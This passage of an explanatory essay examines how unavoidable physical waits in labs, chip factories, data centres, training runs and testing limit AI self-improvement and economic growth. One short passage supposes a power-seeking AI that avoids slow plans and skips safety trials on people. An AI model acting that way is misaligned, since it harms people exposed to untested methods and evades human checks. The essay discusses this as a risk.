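In a *self-driving laboratory*, robots carry out experiments and software uses the results to choose the next ones. The chemistry robot that did 688 experiments in eight days was an early example. It varied ten ingredients and found a mixture that produced hydrogen about six times as fast as its starting mixtures.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein without living cells, and that Ginkgo's automated laboratory had tested them in six rounds. The best cut the cost of the protein by 40%. Robots made such large rounds possible, but GPT-5 still had to wait for each round's results.

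Some automated laboratories also shorten the wait for results. Chemists often pump ingredients through a thin tube and wait, sometimes for up to an hour, for the reaction to settle before they measure it. In 2025, researchers at North Carolina State University described a system that keeps changing the mixture and measures it every half second. It collects at least ten times as much data in the same time and starts producing useful results almost immediately.

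Automation can also produce mistakes faster. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, uses robots to mix and heat powders to make new materials. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data by hand and argued that the software had misidentified many of the products and that none was new.

Biology is harder to automate because so much can go wrong unnoticed. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. Rodriques argues that people will stay closely involved until a robot can pick up a dish and notice an oily residue that shouldn't be there. An AI with good cameras might do this fairly soon, but someone would have to install the cameras and train the AI to recognise what looks wrong.

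### What the two sides disagree about

Kelly expects AI to speed up science, and If Anyone Builds It accepts that AI will sometimes have to wait. Their main factual disagreement is about how much people could learn from existing data and how many rounds of experiments would remain. Both vary by field. AlphaFold supports If Anyone Builds It, because half a century of data was enough to predict most of the protein shapes that biologists had been working out one by one. Simulated cells support Kelly so far, though CellGemma's results suggest that this could change.

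They also have different goals in mind. Kelly writes about curing cancer and ending death from old age. Ending death from old age would require solving many separate problems, and it would take as long as the slowest of them. Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about an AI that wants to gain power and doesn't much care how. If ten projects would take between one and ten years, someone who needs all of them has to wait ten years, but someone who needs only one can choose the quickest and finish in a year.

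An AI trying to gain power could avoid any plan that depended on waiting for mice to grow old. It would also have no reason to run a long trial to check that its methods were safe for people.

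## How far do physical waits slow the development of AI itself?

AI companies need chips, buildings to house them and electricity to run them. Some of these take years to provide, though building a better model doesn't require waiting for biological processes such as ageing. If AI speeds up its own development, the waits for chips, buildings and electricity will affect how far it gets and how soon.

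### From the chip factory to the finished model

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated most of the relevant lead times in 2025. A *lead time* is the time between ordering something and being able to use it. The table adds rough figures for making chips, training a model and testing it.

| Step | Usual duration | Kind of time |
|---|---|---|
| Build an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years | Process, queue and stipulated |
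| Re-equip an existing factory | About 2 years | Mostly queue |
| Turn a blank silicon wafer into chips | 3–5 months | Process and queue |
| Buy tens of thousands of chips | About 6 months | Mostly queue |
| Build a data centre | 1–2 years, or 1–3 for a very large one | Process, queue and stipulated |
| Build a large power plant | 2–3 years | Process, queue and stipulated |
| Train a large model | Weeks to months | Process |
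| Test it | Days to months | Thinking, process and stipulated |

Building a chip factory in the United States has typically taken two and a half to three years. Permits can add more time. Federal environmental reviews averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expects politicians to be more accommodating now. A company that re-equips an old factory avoids most of this delay but still waits 12 to 18 months for machines, largely from the Dutch firm ASML.

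Making chips takes months, and a wafer goes through more than a thousand steps in order. It often spends over half of that time waiting for the next machine rather than being processed. The machines are so expensive that factories keep them busy nearly all the time, which makes queues long. Customers can pay extra to have an urgent batch go first, which makes everyone else wait slightly longer.

Much of the time it usually takes to build a data centre isn't fixed either. Elon Musk's company xAI completed Colossus, which had over 100,000 chips, in 122 days. It saved time by moving into an empty factory in Memphis instead of putting up a new building, and by running gas turbines on the site instead of queuing for a full grid connection. Local campaigners objected that it didn't have the permits it needed for the turbines, but the company disputed that it had to wait for them. Larger sites have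 been slower. Meta expects its Hyperion data centre to take four to five years in all.

Companies rarely have to wait for this whole chain before training a new model. They use chips they already have or can rent within days, while builders work on data centres for later models. The lead times mainly limit how much computing power is available each year. If AI made chip designers and planners ten times faster tomorrow, the number of chips in use next summer would hardly change, because the factories that will make them and most of the data centres that will house them already exist or are under construction.

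### Why longer lead times could slow growth

Epoch AI expects the growth of computing power to slow because bigger projects take longer. A company can rent a few hundred chips, but it probably needs a new data centre for hundreds of thousands, and the industry may need new chip factories for tens of millions. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time.

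The delays add up because investors prefer to pay for a thousandfold expansion in stages, waiting to see whether each stage makes money before they decide on the next. In 2025 OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing equipment, and was expanding it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, after slightly more than five expansions. But if a tenfold increase adds a year, a 2.2-fold increase adds about four months. The first expansion then takes four months longer, the second eight, and the fifth 20. The delays total five years, which matches Epoch AI's revised date of about 2035.

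This estimate depends heavily on how much time each tenfold increase adds. Epoch AI allows that it might be only four months, and the same arithmetic would then give a delay of less than two years. Companies can also apply for permits before they have the money, or open a large site one building at a time.

The assumption about cautious investors looks weaker than the one about construction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI companies still pay for most of their spending with outside investment, which depends on investors' expectations rather than current revenue. It also cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year, so the slowdown is not obvious yet. But it reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months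 of 2026.

Even if total computing power grows more slowly, companies could keep making their training runs bigger for a while by giving them a larger share of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments, so larger runs would leave less for testing new ideas.

### Why a training run takes weeks

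A training run adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate which small changes to the parameters would have helped the model predict it better, and make those changes. Each step starts from the parameters the last one produced, so the steps have to happen in order.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips. The main stage took about 54 days and 240,000 steps, or about 20 seconds a step. More recent figures are hard to find. According to Stanford HAI (2026), companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how long they trained several of their largest systems.

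Adding chips shortens a training run up to a point. Several chips can share a batch, but as more are added, they eventually spend most of each step exchanging results. A team can also use bigger batches and take fewer steps, but beyond a certain size the extra text adds little information about which way to adjust the parameters. Faster chips don't have this problem, because they shorten every step. Training therefore differs from cooking or pregnancy, since the same improvement in hardware can make AI systems think faster and also shorten the wait.

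Companies also train models by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success, which adds another wait. If each attempt takes ten hours and the model needs 500 rounds of learning, the training takes about seven months. Teams can overlap the rounds by training on attempts from a slightly older version of the model, although this works less well as the versions become more different. As companies train AI to do longer tasks, especially those involving real experiments, this part of training may become harder to shorten.

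A long training run can also finish sooner if it starts later. Suppose a run would take T years with today's chips and methods, and that these improve by a factor of f each year. A team that waits w years before starting will finish after:

total time = w + T / f^w

Calculus shows that waiting helps only if T is more than 1/ln f years, in which case a team finishes soonest by starting when the run would take 1/ln f years. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives rough yearly growth rates for the past decade: 1.5-fold for computing power per dollar, 3-fold for the efficiency of algorithms and 2.5-fold for spending.

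| What improves while the team waits | Yearly improvement | Waiting helps if the run would take more than |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.5 times | 30 months |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5 times | 8 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budget | 11 times | 5 months |

A team facing a two-year training run could wait nine months for better hardware and algorithms, train for eight, and finish seven months earlier than if it had started at once. An eight-week run is too short for waiting to save time. The calculation assumes that the team can't add better chips or methods partway through, which real teams sometimes do, and that other people keep making the improvements.

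Companies partly choose how long to test their models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, but the *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that some testers of its newer models had only days. Some tests also depend on how fast people work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks an AI can do by how long they take skilled people. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. To time a month-long task properly, METR would need someone to spend a month doing it.

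### Research that runs on computers

Software researchers can test most ideas without waiting for anything physical. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, divides innovation into choosing a question, finding an idea, designing something specific and testing it. AI already helps a lot with design, since it can screen billions of molecules for a drug or lay out a chip in hours instead of months. But clinical trials take more than ten years by Oettl's figures, and chip designers can't check a chip's reliability until a factory has made it. In software, an AI can go through all four stages thousands of times on a computer.

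The durations of research stages add up, so a chip team that could do layout instantly would still wait months for the factory. Oettl instead multiplies the four stages together to get research productivity. By that formula, designing 100 times faster makes research 100 times as productive, even if each test takes ten years. His remark that a bottleneck at any stage constrains the rest fits a sum better than his formula.

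He also suggests that digital testing explains why the length of tasks AI can do has been doubling about every four months. Digital testing probably helps, but companies have also been spending far more on chips and researchers, so we can't tell from the trend how much is due to fast tests.

AI research also has slow tests. Checking a small change to a program takes minutes, but finding out for certain whether a new training method improves the largest models requires a large training run. Researchers usually try the method on small models and extrapolate, much as doctors use bone density to predict fractures, and the prediction can be wrong for similar reasons. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have been improving about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of the most useful improvements may therefore show little benefit when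 tested on small models.

### Fifty-two times faster, but not twice as fast

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how inefficient the original code was, and that it doesn't mean real training runs are 52 times as fast.

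The company has also published broader measurements:

| What Anthropic measured in 2026 | Times as much or as fast |
|---|---|
| Speed of the training code after Claude rewrote it | 52 |
| Code each engineer adds per day, compared with 2024 | 8 |
| Researchers' output compared with having no AI, by their own median estimate | 4 |
| Overall pace of research compared with having no AI | Less than 2 |

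The last figure is from Anthropic's August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe the pace had doubled. In July, Anthropic had also judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" and was not close to replacing the company's researchers.

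The estimate of four comes from a poll of 130 employees, and the company thinks it is somewhat too high. People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

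Even if the staff are right, the gap between four and two is easy to explain. By Amdahl's law, a fourfold speed-up in some of the work leaves the whole less than twice as fast if that work takes up less than two-thirds of the time. The rest could be training runs that nobody can hurry, but there are several other possibilities:

- People have become a bottleneck. Anthropic says human code review now holds up other work, and that its staff have far more ideas than they can pursue.
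- Some of the extra output is worth less. Staff use Claude for exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs that nobody would otherwise have done.
- Claude is still worse than people at choosing which problems to work on, so researchers may be running more experiments without learning proportionately more.
- Computing power is scarce, and researchers have to wait for chips before they can run an experiment.

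Extra chips would shorten the queue for computing power but might barely shorten a training run, and Anthropic's published figures don't distinguish between the two waits. An inexpensive first step, suggested by Cunningham and colleagues, would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

### Could AI progress feed itself?

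Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI would keep speeding up its own development even if the number of chips and human researchers stopped growing. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. Better AI adds to research effort, more effort makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make better AI. But improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so this loop has to be strong enough to overcome that difficulty.

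They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In their data, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They also estimate that efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, which implies that effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress steady. AI alone can supply that extra effort only if each 4.5-point improvement at least doubles research effort, or increases it by about 15% per point.

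Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, each point has raised their productivity by about 9%. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive. If the overall pace of research has less than doubled, as Anthropic believes, each point has raised that pace by less than 4.5%.

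The threshold is as uncertain as the measurement. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times. Using that estimate in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% figure exceeds but the 4.5% figure does not. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and they think the benefit of each point is rising. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power that staff use to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. Two members of the Cunningham team, writing for METR (2026), list many possible bottlenecks but say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

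Waits affect how fast a self-improvement loop runs, even when they don't affect whether it sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the one used for diseases, and lists the length of a development cycle among the things to measure. Suppose each improvement leads to another that is 1.2 times as large. After a year, improvements are about 1.7 times as large with four-month cycles and about nine times as large with one-month cycles. If each improvement leads to a smaller one, shorter cycles make the process die out sooner.

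Some cycles can take only days or weeks, because a team can retrain an existing model or give it better tools instead of training a new one from scratch. But if the important gains require full training runs followed by months of testing, a team can complete only a few cycles a year.

### Progress on existing hardware

Better algorithms can get much more out of the same chips. At the growth rates given by Genewein and colleagues, algorithms alone would triple *effective* computing power each year if companies stopped buying hardware. Researchers disagree about whether this progress would continue without more chips, and whether AI could greatly speed it up.

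According to Tom's Hardware, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought thinks limited computing power might not slow an acceleration in software until its late stages. Efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments, and better researchers waste fewer experiments. Epoch AI replies that if research needs both thinking and computing power, and neither can replace the other, progress based on software alone will stall.

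Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the stall with a simple model in which capability equals training computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms stop helping once their quality exceeds the computing power. With 100 units of computing power, improving algorithms from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but improving them to 1,000 adds nothing until more chips arrive. They offer this as an extreme case. Researchers may have found algorithms that need ever more chips simply because they expected to have them, and might have found different ones otherwise.

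Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates the chance of self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress if the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed. For this to happen, AI must take over new research tasks quickly enough that the tasks left to people don't slow overall progress. It must also run on little enough computing power for the fixed supply of chips to support enough AI researchers. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of his simulations. The result depends mostly on how fast algorithms become more efficient. Acceleration occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

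The 49% is probably too high as a forecast, because the model counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers. It leaves out limits on the computing power needed for experiments and training, which Epoch AI emphasises. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* adds that as more AI agents work on a problem, they will increasingly repeat one another's work, and it predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

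*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more dramatic result from a model that also lets a richer economy pay for more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. Six years is long enough for companies to build new chip factories and fill several generations of data centres. But if software progress accelerated sharply within a single year, it would have to rely almost entirely on chips already installed or ordered.

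## What do unavoidable waits mean for economic growth?

In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, growth becomes unlimited within six years. A twelve-year-old whisky would still take twelve years to make, but fast growth can make the wait more expensive, because the money tied up in the cask could earn a return elsewhere.

### The price of waiting

Suppose a distiller spends $10 on enough spirit for one bottle and sells it twelve years later. If other investments pay 3% a year, the whisky has to sell for $14.26, or 1.4 times what it cost, to match them. If they pay 30%, it has to sell for $233, or 23 times what it cost. Neither price covers the cask, the warehouse or the spirit that evaporates.

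In general, a good has to repay its starting cost (1 + r)^T times over, where r is the yearly interest rate and T is the wait in years.

| Time from start to sale | Times over at 3% | Times over at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.001 | 1.005 |
| 1 year | 1.03 | 1.3 |
| 3 years | 1.09 | 2.2 |
| 12 years | 1.4 | 23 |
| 60 years | 5.9 | 6.9 million |

A rise in interest from 3% to 30% therefore makes the whisky about 16 times as expensive relative to a loaf of bread, even if nothing changes at the distillery or the bakery. AI and robots might cut the distiller's starting cost from $10 to $1, but at 30% interest the bottle would still have to sell for $23. If the baker's costs fell by the same proportion, bread would cost about a tenth of what it does now.

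There are two main reasons to expect fast growth to raise interest rates. Companies with very profitable projects compete to borrow money, and people who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save. Economists often summarise the second reason with the *Ramsey rule*:

r ≈ ρ + θg

Here g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, ρ is how impatient people are, and θ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, 2% growth corresponds to an interest rate of 3%, and 29% growth to a rate of 30%.

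In practice, growth and interest rates are less closely linked. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for three decades, while savers often earned little more than inflation on their bank deposits, partly because the government capped the rates. But a distiller cares about the best alternative use of the $10, and a fast-growing economy probably offers some very good ones.

Higher interest rates also affect goods that are quick to make but slow to pay for themselves. A landlord who expects 50 years of rent from a house needs to charge about 4% of its cost a year when the interest rate is 3%, but about 30% when the rate is 30%. People spend far more on housing than on whisky, so they would probably notice the effect on housing first.

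*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes another pressure that could discourage slow projects. In its model, AI makes radical inventions easier, but it also helps competitors, so each invention earns money for a shorter time before a better one replaces it. Once AI does enough of the research, companies may switch to smaller improvements. The model covers how ambitious inventions are, but not how long they take. If profits last only a few years, though, companies will presumably also hesitate to start projects that take twelve years.

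### When to sell wine or fell a tree

Economists have used wine and trees to think about waiting since the nineteenth century. William Stanley Jevons and Knut Wicksell both asked how long a merchant should keep a wine that improves with age. The merchant should keep it as long as its yearly percentage gain in value exceeds the interest rate.

Suppose a wine is worth $10 when new and gains $5 every year. Its value rises by 50% in the first year, but by a smaller percentage each year after that. At 3% interest, the merchant should keep it for 32 years and sell it for $170. At 30%, the merchant should sell it after two years for $20, because the next $5 would be a gain of only 25%.

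If interest rates jumped from 3% to 30%, merchants would want to sell most of their old wine immediately, so its price might fall for a while. After that, nobody would keep wine for twelve years unless buyers would pay much more for it. Some rich people probably would, so old wine would become a rarer and more expensive luxury.

A forester who fells a tree can plant another in its place, so keeping a tree for an extra year delays every later tree on the same land. The forester should therefore fell it somewhat earlier than the wine rule suggests. Martin Faustmann, a German forester, worked out how to calculate this in 1849. At 30% interest the correction hardly matters, because a tree felled decades from now is worth almost nothing today.

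Long drug trials, like aging wine, tie up money for years before it earns a return. To break even, money spent at the start of an 18-year cancer trial must return 1.7 times the original amount at 3% annual interest and 112 times at 30%. These figures overstate the burden because companies spread a trial's cost over many years. But companies already avoid long trials, and fast growth could lead them to avoid even more unless governments or charities paid.

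### Growing despite a delay

A delay does not by itself limit how fast an economy can grow. Suppose that each unit people invest returns R units after T years, and that they reinvest everything. Then:

growth per year = R^(1/T) − 1

A company that waits two years for a data centre can still grow by 30% a year if each dollar it invests returns $1.69. The table shows the return that different waits require.

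| Wait | R for 3% growth | R for 30% growth | R for 100% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.03 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 2 years | 1.06 | 1.69 | 4 |
| 5 years | 1.16 | 3.7 | 32 |
| 10 years | 1.34 | 14 | 1,024 |

Some slow processes have very high returns. A good wheat field can yield 40 times as much grain as the farmer sowed, with one harvest a year. A farmer who began with one hectare and resowed the whole harvest every year would need more cropland than the world has by the seventh sowing. The farmer could expand this quickly without the wheat ripening any sooner, and would stop only because of a shortage of land.

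Thinking can raise R even where it can't shorten T. For example, AI might design a factory that produces twice as much for the same money, even if it can't do much to make the factory's concrete set faster. If the wait is two years and R is 1.69, doubling R raises growth from 30% to 84% a year, while halving the wait raises it to 69%. Whenever R is below 2, doubling it helps more than halving the wait, however long the wait is.

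However, a long wait delays the benefit of any improvement. If someone finds a way to double R for a ten-year project, those who adopt it see no extra output for ten years. The required return also rises very steeply as the wait gets longer, as the table's last row shows. In a fast-growing economy, people would therefore put most of their money into projects that pay back quickly.

### Baumol's cost disease

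Baumol's string quartet illustrates a different limit on growth, because the players can't produce more music per hour. As factory workers become more productive, their wages rise, and orchestras must also pay more or their musicians will take other jobs. Economists call the resulting rise in the price of live music *Baumol's cost disease*.

Work that cannot be hurried, such as performing music, can slow the growth of the whole economy. Imagine 100 workers, half making goods and half performing music. Each produces one unit a year, and people always want one unit of music with each unit of goods. If the factory workers become ten times as productive, the economy can produce about 91 units of each instead of 50, with nine people in the factories and 91 performing. If the factory workers become ten times as productive again, output rises only to 99. The first improvement makes the economy 82%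 larger and the second only 9% larger, because by then few people work in factories.

The example is extreme, because real people can listen to less live music and buy more goods instead. Economists in this debate argue most about how willing people are to do this, which they measure with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. It is zero if people insist on fixed proportions, as in the example, and rises as one thing becomes a better replacement for another.

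A *weak link* is a necessary task that improves slowly and limits the output of the whole. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can solve a huge set of equations almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which equations are worth solving.

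### Unlimited software for a 2% gain

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a model of the whole economy around weak links. Total output Y depends on the output Y_i of many tasks:

Y = (Σ Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ below 1

People or machines can do each task, and companies use whichever is cheaper. Because σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even if some tasks are done in infinite amounts. When σ is 0.5, bottlenecks are as strong as in Benjamin Jones's research model with θ at −1.

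Suppose machines became infinitely good at tasks that now account for a share s of all spending. If nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| What becomes unlimited | Share of the economy | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

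Unlimited software would therefore make the United States about 2% richer if σ is 0.5. Jones gives this figure in talks, but the paper's preferred value for σ is 0.3, which makes the gain less than 1%. Replacing all cognitive work would raise output by only 19% if σ is 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, also gives 19%, but for cognitive work that makes up half the economy. With that share, the formula gives 19% if σ is 0.2.

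The results in the lower rows depend heavily on σ, and the evidence for a low value is reasonable but indirect. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many estimates that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, while other recent research puts it between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits on σ, because companies can also automate more tasks when wages rise. They also point out that computers' share of business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to about 3% now, although computing power has grown enormously. If computers could easily replace everything else, their share should have risen.

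The calculation leaves out anything new that people would automate or invent with unlimited software. Jones and Tonetti's full model includes these changes. In it, automation raises output, some of the extra output pays for research, and research improves machines enough for companies to automate more tasks.

They base the model on American history since 1950. They estimate that machines could do a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They also estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. If companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes around half of economic growth to automation. The two figures measure slightly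 different things, and the researchers warn that the paper's numbers may change.

The weakest part is the estimate of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far companies had automated each one by a given year. They call this measurement "heroic". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the 3.6 points fall to 0.1.

They then simulate two futures. In one, automation continues as it has across private business. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. These are the results in the March 2026 version:

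| | Continuing the past | Everything improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |
| Strength of the feedback (Φ) | 0.95 | 2.06 |

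Growth eventually explodes if Φ is above 1. Approximately:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

The 0.5% is how fast people improve, x is the share of the tasks still done by people that machines take over each year, and 3% is the economy's current growth. Across private business, x is about 1.7%, so the feedback is very close to the threshold. A slightly higher x would eventually lead to an explosion, but the difference wouldn't show for generations. In the first future, growth follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do all tasks or never manage the last 3%.

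Jones's slides from a talk in May show somewhat faster growth in both futures, reaching 13% in the faster one. He concludes that growth could explode, but slowly. He also argues that weak links may not slow harm in the same way, because damaging a single essential link, such as the financial system, can cause a disaster.

### Work machines can't do yet

Jones and Tonetti's weak links are tasks that still need people. Their examples include calming an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If robots could do these tasks well, they would remove the shortage of workers. The rewiring might also finish sooner, but the night would last just as long, and most parents wouldn't want kindergarten to be much shorter.

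Most economists' models leave out unavoidable waits, even though economists often call the tasks that still need humans "physical bottlenecks", a term that suggests process time. In Jones and Tonetti's equations, research spending immediately starts producing ideas, and investment immediately adds to the supply of machines. Output grows slowly because there aren't enough people to do the tasks that machines can't.

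Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, divides work into cognitive and physical tasks. *Moravec's paradox* is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, are often hard for machines. In Bara's example, replacing an hour of human work takes 10¹⁴ computer operations if the work is cognitive and 10²¹ if it is physical. Bara assumes that computing power starts at 10²² operations a year and grows by 22% a year, and that 500,000 workers together work a billion hours a year.

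Computers can replace all the cognitive work once they can do 10²³ operations a year, which takes 11.5 years. Replacing the physical work takes 10³⁰ operations a year, which they reach after about 92 years. Between those two dates, workers still earn about half of all income. The 92 years is the time it takes to build enough computers, so building them faster would shorten the wait.

The 92-year figure is not a reliable forecast, because the example treats Bara's starting figure of 10²² as the world's computing capacity per year, when it is an estimate of capacity per *second*. A year contains about 30 million seconds, so correcting only this error would cut the 92 years to about six. Including more than 500,000 workers would lengthen the time again.

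Bara's economy also grows much faster than Jones and Tonetti's during the wait for robots. Both models have a physical bottleneck, and nearly all of the difference comes from σ. Bara's example sets σ to 1, so cheap cognitive work can keep making up for scarce physical work, and output grows by about 10% a year even if the amount of physical work stays the same. With unlimited cognitive work, output would become unlimited too, whereas Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a gain of 19%.

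An unavoidable wait delays extra output and adds to its price, but it doesn't permanently limit the quantity, as a shortage of workers can. If people want more twelve-year-old whisky, distillers can fill more casks, and after twelve years there will be as much as anyone is willing to pay for. But as long as nobody can build a robot nurse, the number of nurses limits how much care a country can provide.

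Waits in research could slow growth more than waits in production, because experiments that build on one another can't run at the same time. Jones and Tonetti's equation for new ideas includes spending and existing ideas but not the time experiments take, so it could overstate how quickly the feedback can speed up.

### Will automation arrive sooner?

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than twice the 13% in Jones's fastest case. The blogger thinks general-purpose robots will match a typical human worker by around 2030. After that, σ between human and machine tasks would stop mattering, because no essential task would need a human. Growth would then depend on other limits, such as energy.

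Jones and Tonetti use the same low elasticity in two simulations that differ in how fast machines improve, and one of them explodes before 2060. This is evidence against Bayesian Investor's claim that Jones's slow growth comes almost entirely from the low elasticity. Bayesian Investor's main disagreement with Jones is also about how fast machines improve. Bayesian Investor even expects that Jones's model would produce forecasts similar to the blog's if it assumed that robots would arrive as early as the blog does.

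The evidence for robots by 2030 is weaker. Bayesian Investor relies partly on METR's finding that AI can complete increasingly long tasks, and claims that this trend will extend to physical work. METR's tasks mostly involve software, which an AI can practise thousands of times on a computer. Robots also need hands, motors and factories, which companies take time to build. On the other hand, Jones and Tonetti's data on particular industries end between 2017 and 2021, so they can't show whether recent AI has changed the trend in those industries.

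Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the structure of the model. Coey was responding to an earlier draft, in which output was only 4% higher by 2040, but the main objections still apply:

- Inventors would concentrate on bottlenecks, because solving them pays best. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern.
- The model has one stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI research that speeds up further AI research.
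- AI might make it easier to find new ideas, but the model assumes that research works as it always has.
- Companies could add digital workers much faster than the human population grows.

The first objection seems the most important. Jones himself says that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce, so investors have a strong incentive to work on them. But money can remove a shortage of skill more directly than it can remove a wait. If electricians are scarce, someone can get rich by inventing a robot that rewires buildings. Someone can also get rich by finding a surrogate endpoint that shortens a five-year trial, but first has to collect the evidence for it, which may take years.

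Digital workers could greatly increase the supply of accountants and programmers, but they couldn't do physical tasks such as changing a patient's sheets. According to Jones and Tonetti's formula, even unlimited digital workers would bring only a modest one-off gain unless they also helped to invent robots that can do such tasks.

### Explosive growth despite bottlenecks

Davidson and colleagues distinguish between kinds of research. Their model has two feedback loops. In the first, research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, so better software can help people design better chips. The second runs through the whole economy, because a richer society can pay for more research. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they describe how AI could improve both other technologies and the production of ordinary goods.

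Ideas also get harder to find, which weakens both loops. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to outweigh this, even if neither is strong enough alone. That is why growth explodes in the simulation even though machines take over little extra work outside software.

Bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth as long as machines take over new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth under some conditions, so the two teams disagree more about how quickly weak links could be overcome than about whether they can be. Davidson and colleagues assume that software research becomes fully automated and base their simulation on recent trends in AI, while Jones and Tonetti start from 70 years of gradual automation across the whole economy. Neither assumption is obviously right for the next ten years. Cunningham and colleagues say researchers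 still need to measure the strength of these economic feedback loops.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, questions another common assumption, that research speeds up in proportion to the number of AI researchers. A country that doubles its bakers, ovens and flour can bake at least twice as much bread. But if it doubles its researchers and laboratories, the second half may just repeat the first half's discoveries, and two copies of the same blueprint are hardly more useful than one. To make twice as much progress, researchers have to divide the work into different parts and combine the results, which isn't always possible. Models that assume proportional speedup could therefore predict an explosion too early.

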